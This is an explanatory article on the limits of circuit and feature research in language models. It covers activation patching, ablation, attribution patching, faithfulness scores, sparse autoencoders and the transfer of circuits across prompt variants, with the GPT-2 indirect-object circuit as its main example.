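# Limits of Circuit and Feature Research in Language Models

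## How a circuit or feature claim is made

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by the computations inside it. For language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text, these explanations are usually circuits or features. A circuit is a small group of the model's internal parts, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. A feature is one entry in a learned list of patterns that researchers use to break the model's internal numbers into simpler pieces. Researchers usually label each feature with a human idea, such as "French text" or "a name that has already occurred".

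Researchers can rarely read a circuit or feature explanation directly off a model's weights. They usually infer it from experiments, which differ in the claims they can support. Most circuits to date come from small models, and repeating an extraction can produce a different circuit for the same behaviour. Readers therefore need to know exactly what the researchers measured before interpreting a result.

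### The parts of a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). An attention head carries information between positions in the text. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then brings in a mixture of information from them in proportion to the weights. When a head puts most of its weight on one token, researchers say that it attends to that token. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately.

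Both kinds of component add their output to the vector they read instead of overwriting it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream, and later components can read what earlier ones wrote there. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position, either the stream itself or a single component's contribution to it. At the last position, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

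Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can draw the model as a graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual convention, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins two nodes when the later one reads the earlier one's output from the stream. A circuit is a subgraph made up of a few of these nodes and edges.

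### The indirect-object circuit

The natural next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, arrives at that word. They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56. Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, a difference of 3.56 on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

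The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. This comparison leaves out all other words, and the right name's probability was only 49% on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task. Different prompts or a stricter rule for what counts as correct may explain the gap.

A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that groups of attention heads carry out these steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has been repeated, along with its position. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read that signal and steer the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name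 mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Of the other four classes, two detect the repetition by another route, the negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and the backup name movers do little until a researcher disables the ordinary name movers.

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, which replaces what a head sends along one chosen route and leaves its other routes unchanged. For three heads in the later layers, replacing their direct contribution to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference. The researchers studied what these three heads do only after locating them. The heads gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. In a separate test of copying, the name supplied to each head was among its five highest-scoring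 outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then repeated the search one step further back to find the heads that determine where the name movers attend.

Disabling all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Path patching refines activation patching, the basic experiment of the field. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a variant with a different answer. For the example above, they would replace the second "John" with "Mary", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary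 gave an apple to", where the answer is "John". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. If the output moves back towards "Mary", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

Researchers express the patch's effect as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. They subtract the corrupted logit difference from the patched one, then divide by the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 in the clean run, -3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The patch has restored (0 + 3) / (3 + 3), or half, of the behaviour. Researchers repeat this for every head and plot the results. Current teaching material, such as *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, still presents the method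 with these three runs.

The same experiment can also be run in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the version above denoising. It tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original was necessary. If the answer requires both part A and part B, corrupting A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone has no effect while B remains corrupted. If either part is enough by itself, as with the name movers and their backups, corrupting one changes little, but restoring one brings the answer back. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism.

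Denoising can also overstate the importance of a late component. In the clean run, that component has already received the clean output of everything before it, so restoring its activation can restore the whole behaviour even when earlier components did most of the computation.

### Removing parts by ablation

Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation, and the result depends on the replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of prompts, so it erases only the information that varies across the set. For the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names and no repeats. The ablated heads therefore kept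 the information that a name stands in a given place but lost the information that it had occurred before. Resample ablation copies the activation from one other prompt, which makes it the same as activation patching in the noising direction.

Researchers also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component reads from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of those components reads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies along six such choices and found that no two studies agreed on all of them. They also showed experimentally that small changes in these choices can greatly change a circuit's score, so the score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

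### Attribution patching

Exact patching is slow, since each component needs its own run on each pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, so testing them one at a time takes 156 patched runs per pair, and the edges between them are far more numerous. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. It takes the gradient of the output measure, which tells how fast the measure changes when an activation moves slightly, and multiplies it by the distance between the two activations:

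effect of patching ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to every edge of a model at once, using two forward runs and one backward run. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of the estimate and keeps the top ones. This procedure is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

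The estimate is exact only if the output measure changes linearly between the clean and corrupted activations. Syed and colleagues compared estimated with exact effects on a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak fit (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). Averaged over three tasks, EAP was still better than ACDC, an automated method that uses exact patching, at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Estimates can evidently be inaccurate for individual effects and still rank them well enough to be useful.

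A worse problem is that the gradient at the clean activation can be zero, in which case the estimated effect is zero even if the part matters. *SAGE* (2024) describes the common remedy, integrated gradients, which uses gradients at several points between the clean activation and the corrupted one. EAP with integrated gradients is called EAP-IG, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses it for all its circuit searches. EAP-IG takes more compute than plain EAP but still doesn't need a separate run for every component.

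### The faithfulness score

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour survives. A common score for this, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses among others, is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the measure of behaviour, usually the average logit difference. C is the circuit with everything else ablated, G is the full model, and "empty" is the model with every part ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 2.2 for the circuit, 3.0 for the full model and -1.0 for the empty model. The circuit is 3.2 above the empty model and the full model is 4.0 above it, so faithfulness is 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8.

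The subtraction is easy to overlook when comparing papers. Dividing 2.2 by 3.0 without it gives 0.73 for the same circuit. Wang and colleagues used the plain gap between the circuit and the model. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so they concluded that the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. That 87% is a different quantity from a normalised 0.87 in another paper.

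*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) gives 0 to 1 as the typical range of the normalised score, but the formula allows values outside it. Models contain parts that push against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. A circuit that leaves them out can do better than the full model and score above 1. In the example above, a logit difference of 3.4 gives 4.4 / 4.0 = 1.1. A circuit made up mostly of such parts can do worse than the empty model and score below 0. A logit difference of -1.4 gives -0.1. A small denominator can also inflate the score. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 and the empty one 2.9, a circuit at 3.2 has a faithfulness of 3.

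*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies garden-path sentences, whose openings invite a wrong reading, and reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one type and 0.20 for another. The high score is as worrying as the low one, because it also means the circuit behaves quite unlike the model it is meant to explain. Even a score near 1 can be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a researcher who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may appear to have recovered everything.

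Measuring faithfulness also cannot reveal a missing duplicate. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either can produce the answer, a circuit with just one of them can still be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same parts from the circuit and the full model and compared how much each deteriorated. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. When they searched for damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit, without backup or negative heads, came closer to the model on faithfulness (a gap of 0.1) but failed the completeness test far more easily.

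### Probes, sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

Many studies start from a property of the text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict such a property from a model's activations. To test whether GPT-2 small's activations encode which of two names repeats, a researcher could save the activation at the last token of each of several thousand sentences, label each activation by whether the first or second name repeats, and train a probe on them. High accuracy on new sentences would show that the activation contains this information in a form that a simple classifier can use. The experiment doesn't change the model's computation, so it cannot show whether any later component uses the information.

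Sparse dictionaries are trained without a list of properties to look for. Single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and researchers suspect that models store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate the mixture. It converts an activation h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as b + Dz, where b is a fixed offset and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training balances a small squared distance between h and its reconstruction against the need for few or small coefficients, as described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026). Neither goal refers to meaning, so a person or another model labels each feature afterwards, typically by looking at texts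 on which it is active. The part of h that the dictionary fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error. A transcoder is similar but predicts a component's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the component's computation.

Attribution graphs link such features to explain how a model processes a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders to replace the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model. The replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only half of a varied set of test prompts. To study one prompt, they therefore add the reconstruction errors back in and fix the attention weights at their original values, which makes the outputs match exactly. An arrow in the graph shows how much one active feature contributes to another or to the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold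 but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Because these corrections guarantee the exact match, it does not prove that the two models work alike. The team therefore also perturbed features in the original model, and the effects mostly matched the graph's predictions, with some deviations. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For the sentence about Mary and John, it would leave out the central step of the known circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend.

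### Four claims that need different evidence

These methods produce similar-looking results that can support different conclusions, and Lamsiyah and colleagues argue for keeping those conclusions separate. In research on SAEs, they distinguish whether a dictionary recovers the structure it is supposed to find, whether a feature's description makes correct predictions, whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses, and whether a feature is useful for some task. Success on one does not imply success on another. A similar division applies to probes and circuits.

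| Claim | Example in the name task | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A property can be read from the activations | A probe predicts which name repeats | Accuracy on unseen prompts, compared with a baseline |
| A feature matches a description | A feature is active on repeated names and on little else | Correct predictions on unseen text, including near misses |
| Changing a part changes the output | Patching the S-inhibition heads favours "John" | A controlled intervention with a measured effect |
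| The model itself computes the answer this way | GPT-2 small detects the repetition, avoids that name and copies the other | Tests of the intermediate steps and of alternative routes in the unmodified model |

Most of the limits of circuit and feature research arise when evidence for one of these claims is offered as evidence for another. The problem is least obvious in the step from the third claim to the fourth, because a successful intervention feels like proof of a mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues use a small example, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues, to show why this step can fail. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, and the output is the sum of the second and third. Prompt A produces (2, 0, 1) and prompt B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. The first number also distinguishes the prompts,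 but nothing later in the model uses it. Patching from A into B along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. The patch raises the output by changing the second number, which is normally zero on both prompts, and leaves the third number unchanged.

An intervention that has little effect can mislead in the opposite way. Removing all three name movers caused only a 5% drop because other heads compensated, so the small drop doesn't show that the name movers hardly matter.

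For the fourth claim, the most persuasive evidence in the original study of the indirect-object circuit is a prediction about new inputs. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team cautioned that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that on the altered sentences the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern their analysis had not covered.

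## Choosing the prompts: wording, position and tokens

Wang and colleagues extracted the indirect-object circuit from sentences that repeat only one name. When they repeated both names, GPT-2 small behaved in ways that the circuit did not account for. Any circuit depends on its prompts in this way, because an extraction method works only from a list of prompts and their correct answers, not from a researcher's description of the behaviour, such as "identifying the indirect object". Other prompts that fit the same description may give a different circuit.

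### From a behaviour to a prompt set

Researchers usually start with a template, a sentence with slots for names, places or numbers, and fill these to produce hundreds of prompts with known answers. They check that the model usually answers correctly, because otherwise there is no behaviour to explain. They then pair each clean prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the clue to the answer. The extraction method scores every edge on every pair, averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

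The corrupted prompt determines which parts of the computation the experiment can detect. In the sentence about Mary and John, changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the answer, but a name still occurs twice. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses a random third name instead, so no name repeats. Suppose an attention head signals only that some name has occurred twice. Its activation would be the same with "John" or "Mary" in that place, so patching it would have no effect and the head would look irrelevant. With a third name, its activation changes, and patching can reveal the head.

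The experiment also can't reveal anything the model computes before the first changed word. Attention heads read only the current and earlier positions, so two prompts produce identical activations until the point where they differ. This matters for entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists which item is in which lettered box and then asks about one of the boxes. Rai and colleagues corrupt these prompts by changing only the letter in the final question to one that is not in the list, so the model processes the list identically in both runs. If it ties each item to its box while reading the list, a circuit could leave out that step and still be perfectly faithful, because ablating the step with activations from the corrupted prompt changes nothing.

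The method itself imposes two more restrictions. The clean and corrupted prompts need the same number of tokens so that their activations line up position by position. The answer also has to be a single token for the logit difference to measure all of it. Researchers therefore choose names and numbers that meet both conditions and don't test the circuit on the rest.

### One circuit from two tasks

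Researchers cannot tell from a faithfulness score whether the prompts used to find a circuit share one mechanism. To show this, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears to handle differently. Half of their 600 prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =" and half were entity-binding prompts. They ran EAP-IG on the mixture, kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. They did the same for circuits extracted from each task alone.

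| Prompts used for extraction | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | -0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on addition as the addition circuit and at least as well on binding as the binding circuit. It works on both tasks because EAP-IG combined two circuits into one. About 28% of the mixed circuit's edges also occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither.

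Averaging edge scores over a mixture of prompts can merge two common mechanisms and miss a rare one. Suppose an edge scores 0.8 on every addition prompt and 0 on every binding prompt. If the prompts are split evenly, its average is 0.4, still higher than that of an edge that scores 0.1 on everything. If only 5% of the prompts were additions, its average would be 0.04 and the edge might be dropped.

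The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, and in the one case they checked with exact patching, on GPT-2 small. With plain EAP it held in seven of nine. One exception was addition and entity binding on the Llama model, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on binding. Mixing prompts does not always produce a circuit that works for both tasks, but when it does, researchers cannot tell from the good score that the prompts mixed two tasks.

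### Variants of one task

Researchers may assume that all prompts for one task use the same mechanism. Rai and colleagues tested this with 32 variants of four tasks: indirect-object identification, entity binding, addition and continuing a repeated sequence of names. Some variants of the indirect-object task used the passive voice, reversed the order of the names or replaced "Mary" with "Person X". The entity-binding variants changed, among other things, the number of items in the list and the position of the item asked about.

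They compared only variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, the Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model of similar size. For each pair, they extracted a circuit from each variant and tested it on the other variant's prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the one extracted from those prompts by more than a noise margin.

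Of the 136 pairs, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one and 7 in neither. These totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. All nine pairs of sequence variants transferred both ways, compared with 3 of 21 indirect-object pairs. When letters replaced names, transfer failed in both directions on all three models, which suggests that the "indirect-object circuit" in such a study is at least partly a circuit for people's names.

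The effect of position is easiest to see in Qwen with eight-item lists. The table gives faithfulness for three of the eight positions.

| Circuit extracted from questions about | Tested on 1st item | Tested on 4th item | Tested on 8th item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st item | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 4th item | 1.35 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 8th item | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth item, the first-item circuit scores 0.27 and the eighth-item circuit 0.93. The paper's main text says the first-item circuit falls from 0.93 to 0.27, but the detailed results give its starting score as 0.80. It still scores 0.68 on the seventh item, so most of the drop comes at the eighth and last item. A study that always asked about the first item would miss this drop.

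The counts of failed transfers need careful reading, because a circuit can fail to transfer when it was poor from the start. On Qwen, the circuit extracted from three-item lists scores only 0.41 on three-item lists, while the circuits from two-item and four-item lists score 0.82 and 0.90 on the same prompts. The model evidently has edges that can handle three-item lists, but EAP-IG did not select enough of them. This weak circuit accounts for six of the 86 one-way results. The noise margin does not correct for this, because Rai and colleagues estimated it by resampling the test prompts without repeating the extraction.

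Scores above 1 cause another problem. On Qwen, the circuit for the eighth item scores 0.96 on questions about the third item, whose own circuit scores 1.08. The rule counts this as a failed transfer, although 0.96 is closer than 1.08 to the full model's score of 1. The circuit from eight-item lists scores 1.98 on two-item lists and counts as a success, even though it produces almost twice the full model's effect.

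Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, propose a score that avoids this. If f is the usual faithfulness score, theirs equals

1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

It penalises overshooting as much as undershooting and stays between 0 and 1. A score of 1.98 becomes 0.02, 1.08 becomes 0.92, and 0.96 stays the same. Recomputing the 136 comparisons this way would probably change some outcomes in both directions. The largest failures, such as the fall to 0.27 on the last item, would remain.

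### Grouping prompts before extraction

If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, one remedy is to separate the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues do this by computing edge scores for each prompt and keeping the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total score. They compress each set into 20 numbers, use a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar edges, and extract one circuit from each group.

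The clustering method gets no task labels, yet it never grouped prompts from different tasks together on any of the three models. On GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of indirect-object and sequence prompts into seven groups, some of which also matched particular variants. Circuits from the sequence groups scored close to zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, and vice versa. Random groups of the same sizes gave circuits that worked on both tasks, as expected from the averaging argument.

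Within a task the method is less reliable. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, it mostly put the two variants in separate groups, and in four of the seven the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random grouping produced a visible boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than chance. Rai and colleagues also had to supply the right number of groups, because their automatic rule typically found ten where there were only two or three variants. A researcher with an unfamiliar task would not know the right number.

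The grouping also uses the same edge scores as the extraction. If those scores are noisy, the clusters may reflect the noise, and the circuits extracted from them will contain different edges. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses until the circuits fail on each other's unseen prompts and circuits from random groups do not.

### Different edges can do the same job

Two circuits can share few edges and still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. Because the words are unrelated in meaning, the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task.

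They used four frequency bands and a control set that sampled words according to their natural frequency. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, which are open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters here, for a total of 75 circuits. They extracted the circuits with ACDC, which repeatedly removes edges that have little effect on the output.

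At first sight the circuits looked specialised by word frequency. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, as measured by the Jaccard index (the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either). In the largest model, circuits from rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. The usual interpretation would be that rare words need mechanisms that common words do not.

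To test this, the team started with the edges present in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges handled rare words specifically, they should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, however, a band's own edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. The edges that seemed specific to one band were useful for all of them, and ACDC had apparently selected among several paths that could perform the same function.

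The circuits have many edges in common, which supports this reading, but the edges shared by all of them do not form a complete circuit. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. Edges found in all five kept between 14% and 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, whether that activation came from the same band or a different one. This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer however the model found it. In the 410-million-parameter model, for example, they worked best at layer 23 of 24.

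The models' predictions did settle later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61% to 72%). The same circuit can evidently take longer on harder inputs.

The study's main weakness is that it has no positive control. The researchers tried to create a version of the task that would require another mechanism by making the models copy in reverse, but the models never got it right. The researchers therefore could not show that their tests would detect two mechanisms if a model had them. The comparison of addition and entity binding partly fills this gap because a transfer test did separate two tasks there, but it does not show how small a difference such a test can detect.

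These findings are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, whose prompt variants often change more than the choice of words. Asking about the last item in a list, or replacing a name with a letter, may give the model a different clue, but replacing a word with a rarer or more common one leaves the pattern the model has to copy unchanged.

### Keeping edges or whole components

Whether a circuit transfers also depends on how much of the model the test leaves intact. Suppose an attention head has edges to 50 later components and the circuit includes two of those edges. An edge-level test keeps those two and ablates the other 48, while a source-level test keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

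Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, on the edges shared by all five of their conditions, source-level testing raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. An incomplete circuit can thus look almost perfect because information flows through edges that the extraction method did not select.

This matters particularly when comparing circuits. If two incomplete circuits contain roughly the same heads, a source-level test can restore the missing edges in both and make them look interchangeable. Researchers who claim only that certain heads matter may reasonably keep all of those heads' outgoing edges, but they need the edge-level test to support claims about specific connections.

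### Name order and unusual sentences

A small change of template can produce a different circuit, even within a standard task. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into recurring groups, or prompt families, associated with features of the template such as the order of the names. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the results, a name mover head could keep its general role while the internal signals it carried varied considerably between templates. Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one family work on another.

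Rai and colleagues ran such a test on name order. They compared sentences that name the indirect object first, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with sentences that start "When John and Mary". They extracted a circuit for each order from GPT-2 small with exact patching, so errors in the gradient estimate cannot explain the result. The "Mary"-first circuit scored only 0.54 on "John"-first sentences, compared with 0.94 for the circuit extracted from those sentences. But the "John"-first circuit scored 0.93 on "Mary"-first sentences, compared with 0.87 for the "Mary"-first circuit.

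The second circuit therefore works for both orders. Prompt families help find inputs on which a circuit may fail, but this result could arise without two separate mechanisms. One mechanism may need more edges in one order than in the other, or the two orders may partly share a mechanism.

Failures can also occur within a single template. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit on adversarial inputs, which are chosen because the circuit does badly on them. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the circuit failed systematically in these tests on certain kinds of input, including quite ordinary ones. An average can hide such failures. If a circuit scores 1.0 on 90 prompts and -0.3 on ten, its average is 0.87, which many readers would take as a good result. If all ten failures involve the same object or pair of names, they suggest that part of the explanation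 is missing. Researchers should therefore report the lowest scores along with the average, and inspect the prompts that scored lowest.

### Circuits for a single prompt

Explaining only one prompt at a time would avoid the problem of mixed prompts. Wu and Barez call the result a query circuit and find that standard methods are worse at producing one than at producing a circuit for a whole set of prompts. With a budget of 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, circuits extracted from single indirect-object prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average. A circuit extracted from the whole set recovered about 65% on that set. They attribute the gap partly to noisy gradients, which can give an irrelevant edge a high score on one prompt by chance. Averaging over many prompts removes most of these errors, but it risks merging mechanisms if the prompts are varied.

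The difficulty grows with ordinary questions. On multiple-choice astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, more than a quarter of all the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, before its circuits did better than random ones. Good corrupted prompts are also harder to write without a template. For one marketing question, the model preferred the right answer by 0.17 in probability on the original prompt and by 0.39 on the corrupted one, so the corruption increased the preference. The usual faithfulness formula then divides by a negative number. It gave a score of 1.32 to a circuit whose preference was only 0.09, compared with the model's 0.17.

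In one case study, Wu and Barez found an indirect-object prompt from which EAP-IG could not extract a faithful circuit. Circuits extracted from paraphrases worked on the original prompt, so the model contained a suitable circuit that the search had missed. A failed search can also explain why two wordings give different circuits, so a researcher should test circuits from other wordings on a prompt before concluding that the model treats it differently.

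Their method builds on this observation by generating several candidate circuits and choosing the best. On questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average. Choosing the best of many candidates tends to inflate the score on the prompt used for the search. Testing the chosen circuit on more paraphrases would show how much of its performance carries over to other wordings.

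### Names and numbers that span several tokens

Most circuit studies avoid words that the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, would split. Rai and colleagues accept only additions in which the numbers and the answer are single tokens. The Llama tokenizer keeps most two- and three-digit numbers whole, but the GPT-2 and Qwen tokenizers do not, so the researchers extract addition circuits only from Llama. Comparing addition circuits across all three models would mean comparing different tasks. If a model writes 60 as "6" and "0", its first output token shows only that the answer starts with a 6, which is also true of 63 and 600.

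Measured accuracy can vary greatly with the wording of the prompt. Qwen scored 85.0% on questions of the form "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" but 17.2% on "How much is 20 plus 40?" and 28.6% on plain expressions. Rai and colleagues warn that the expected answer for this model was only a fragment of the number, so the low scores do not show that Qwen cannot add. The variation suggests that the format of the prompt strongly affects what the model outputs first.

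Bayat Makou and colleagues also restrict their tokens to complete lower-case words that start with a space and contain only unaccented letters. These choices let them isolate the effect of frequency, but their conclusion that rare and common words share a circuit does not cover rare words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Rai and colleagues' variants also leave out names that span several tokens and changes in spacing.

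A circuit may not transfer to prompts where names span several tokens or appear at the start of the text. A model that copies a two-token name has to produce the first token and then the second, but a circuit measured only on the first prediction doesn't show how the model makes the next one. Two different names may also share their first token, so a duplicate token head could react as if a name had been repeated. In GPT-2, a word at the start of a text usually lacks the leading space that is part of its token elsewhere. "Mary" in first position and "Mary" later can therefore be different tokens, and a head that matches identical tokens might miss the repetition. These are predictions that a transfer test would settle.

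Splitting a word into several tokens also shifts the positions of the tokens after it. In the graphs that Rai and colleagues use, each node represents a component, such as an attention head, at every position in the prompt, so the circuit does not separate what the head does while the model processes a list from what it does at the final question. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) developed a position-aware form of circuit discovery that treats a component's connections at different positions separately. The resulting circuit is more specific, but the researcher must decide which positions correspond when one name has two tokens and another has three.

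### The transfer table

The most useful check on the choice of prompts is a table with a row for each circuit and a column for each kind of prompt. For the indirect-object task, a researcher would start with the original template and add reworded versions, such as one in the passive voice or one with an extra sentence. Other versions would reverse the names or move them further from the end. The rest would use two-token names, names that share a first token, and names at the start of the text. Each replacement name should have the same number of tokens as the original, so that the clean and corrupted versions stay aligned.

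The researcher first checks the model's accuracy on every version, because a drop in faithfulness where the model often fails may reflect the difficulty of the prompts. GPT-2 small is right on 98.8% of sentences with the indirect object first but on only 60.8% of those with three people. The researcher then extracts a circuit for each version, using the same method and number of edges, and repeats the extraction on fresh prompts because a single run can be unrepresentative. Finally, the researcher tests every circuit on unseen prompts from every version, ablating individual edges, and records both the usual faithfulness score and Wu and Barez's bounded score.

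Edge overlap is a poor substitute for this table. Across Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 when circuits transferred both ways, 0.55 when they transferred only one way, and 0.45 when they failed in both directions. Even two circuits extracted from separate halves of the same prompt set had an index of 0.58, so low overlap is at most a reason to look more closely.

| Result for versions A and B | Most reasonable conclusion |
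|---|---|
| A's circuit does badly on A's own prompts | The extraction failed, so its transfer scores reveal little about the mechanism |
| Both circuits work on both versions | There is no evidence of two mechanisms, even if the circuits share few edges |
| Only one circuit works on both | One circuit may contain the other, or the mechanisms may partly overlap; larger circuits and repeated extractions can help to decide |
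| Each works only on its own version, in repeated extractions | The two versions probably rely on different mechanisms |

Even the last result is not proof, because many circuits can fit the same behaviour and the search may have missed one that works for both versions. A circuit extracted from a mixture of A and B may contain both mechanisms, so the researcher has to trace what its edges do on each version and check whether the same intermediate steps produce the answer.

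## Extracting a circuit from noisy scores

Circuits from two kinds of prompt can differ because the model treats the prompts differently or because extraction is noisy. Rai and colleagues found such noise when they extracted circuits from two halves of one prompt set. Before interpreting a difference between circuits, a researcher has to know how much circuits vary when the task stays the same.

### From edge scores to a circuit

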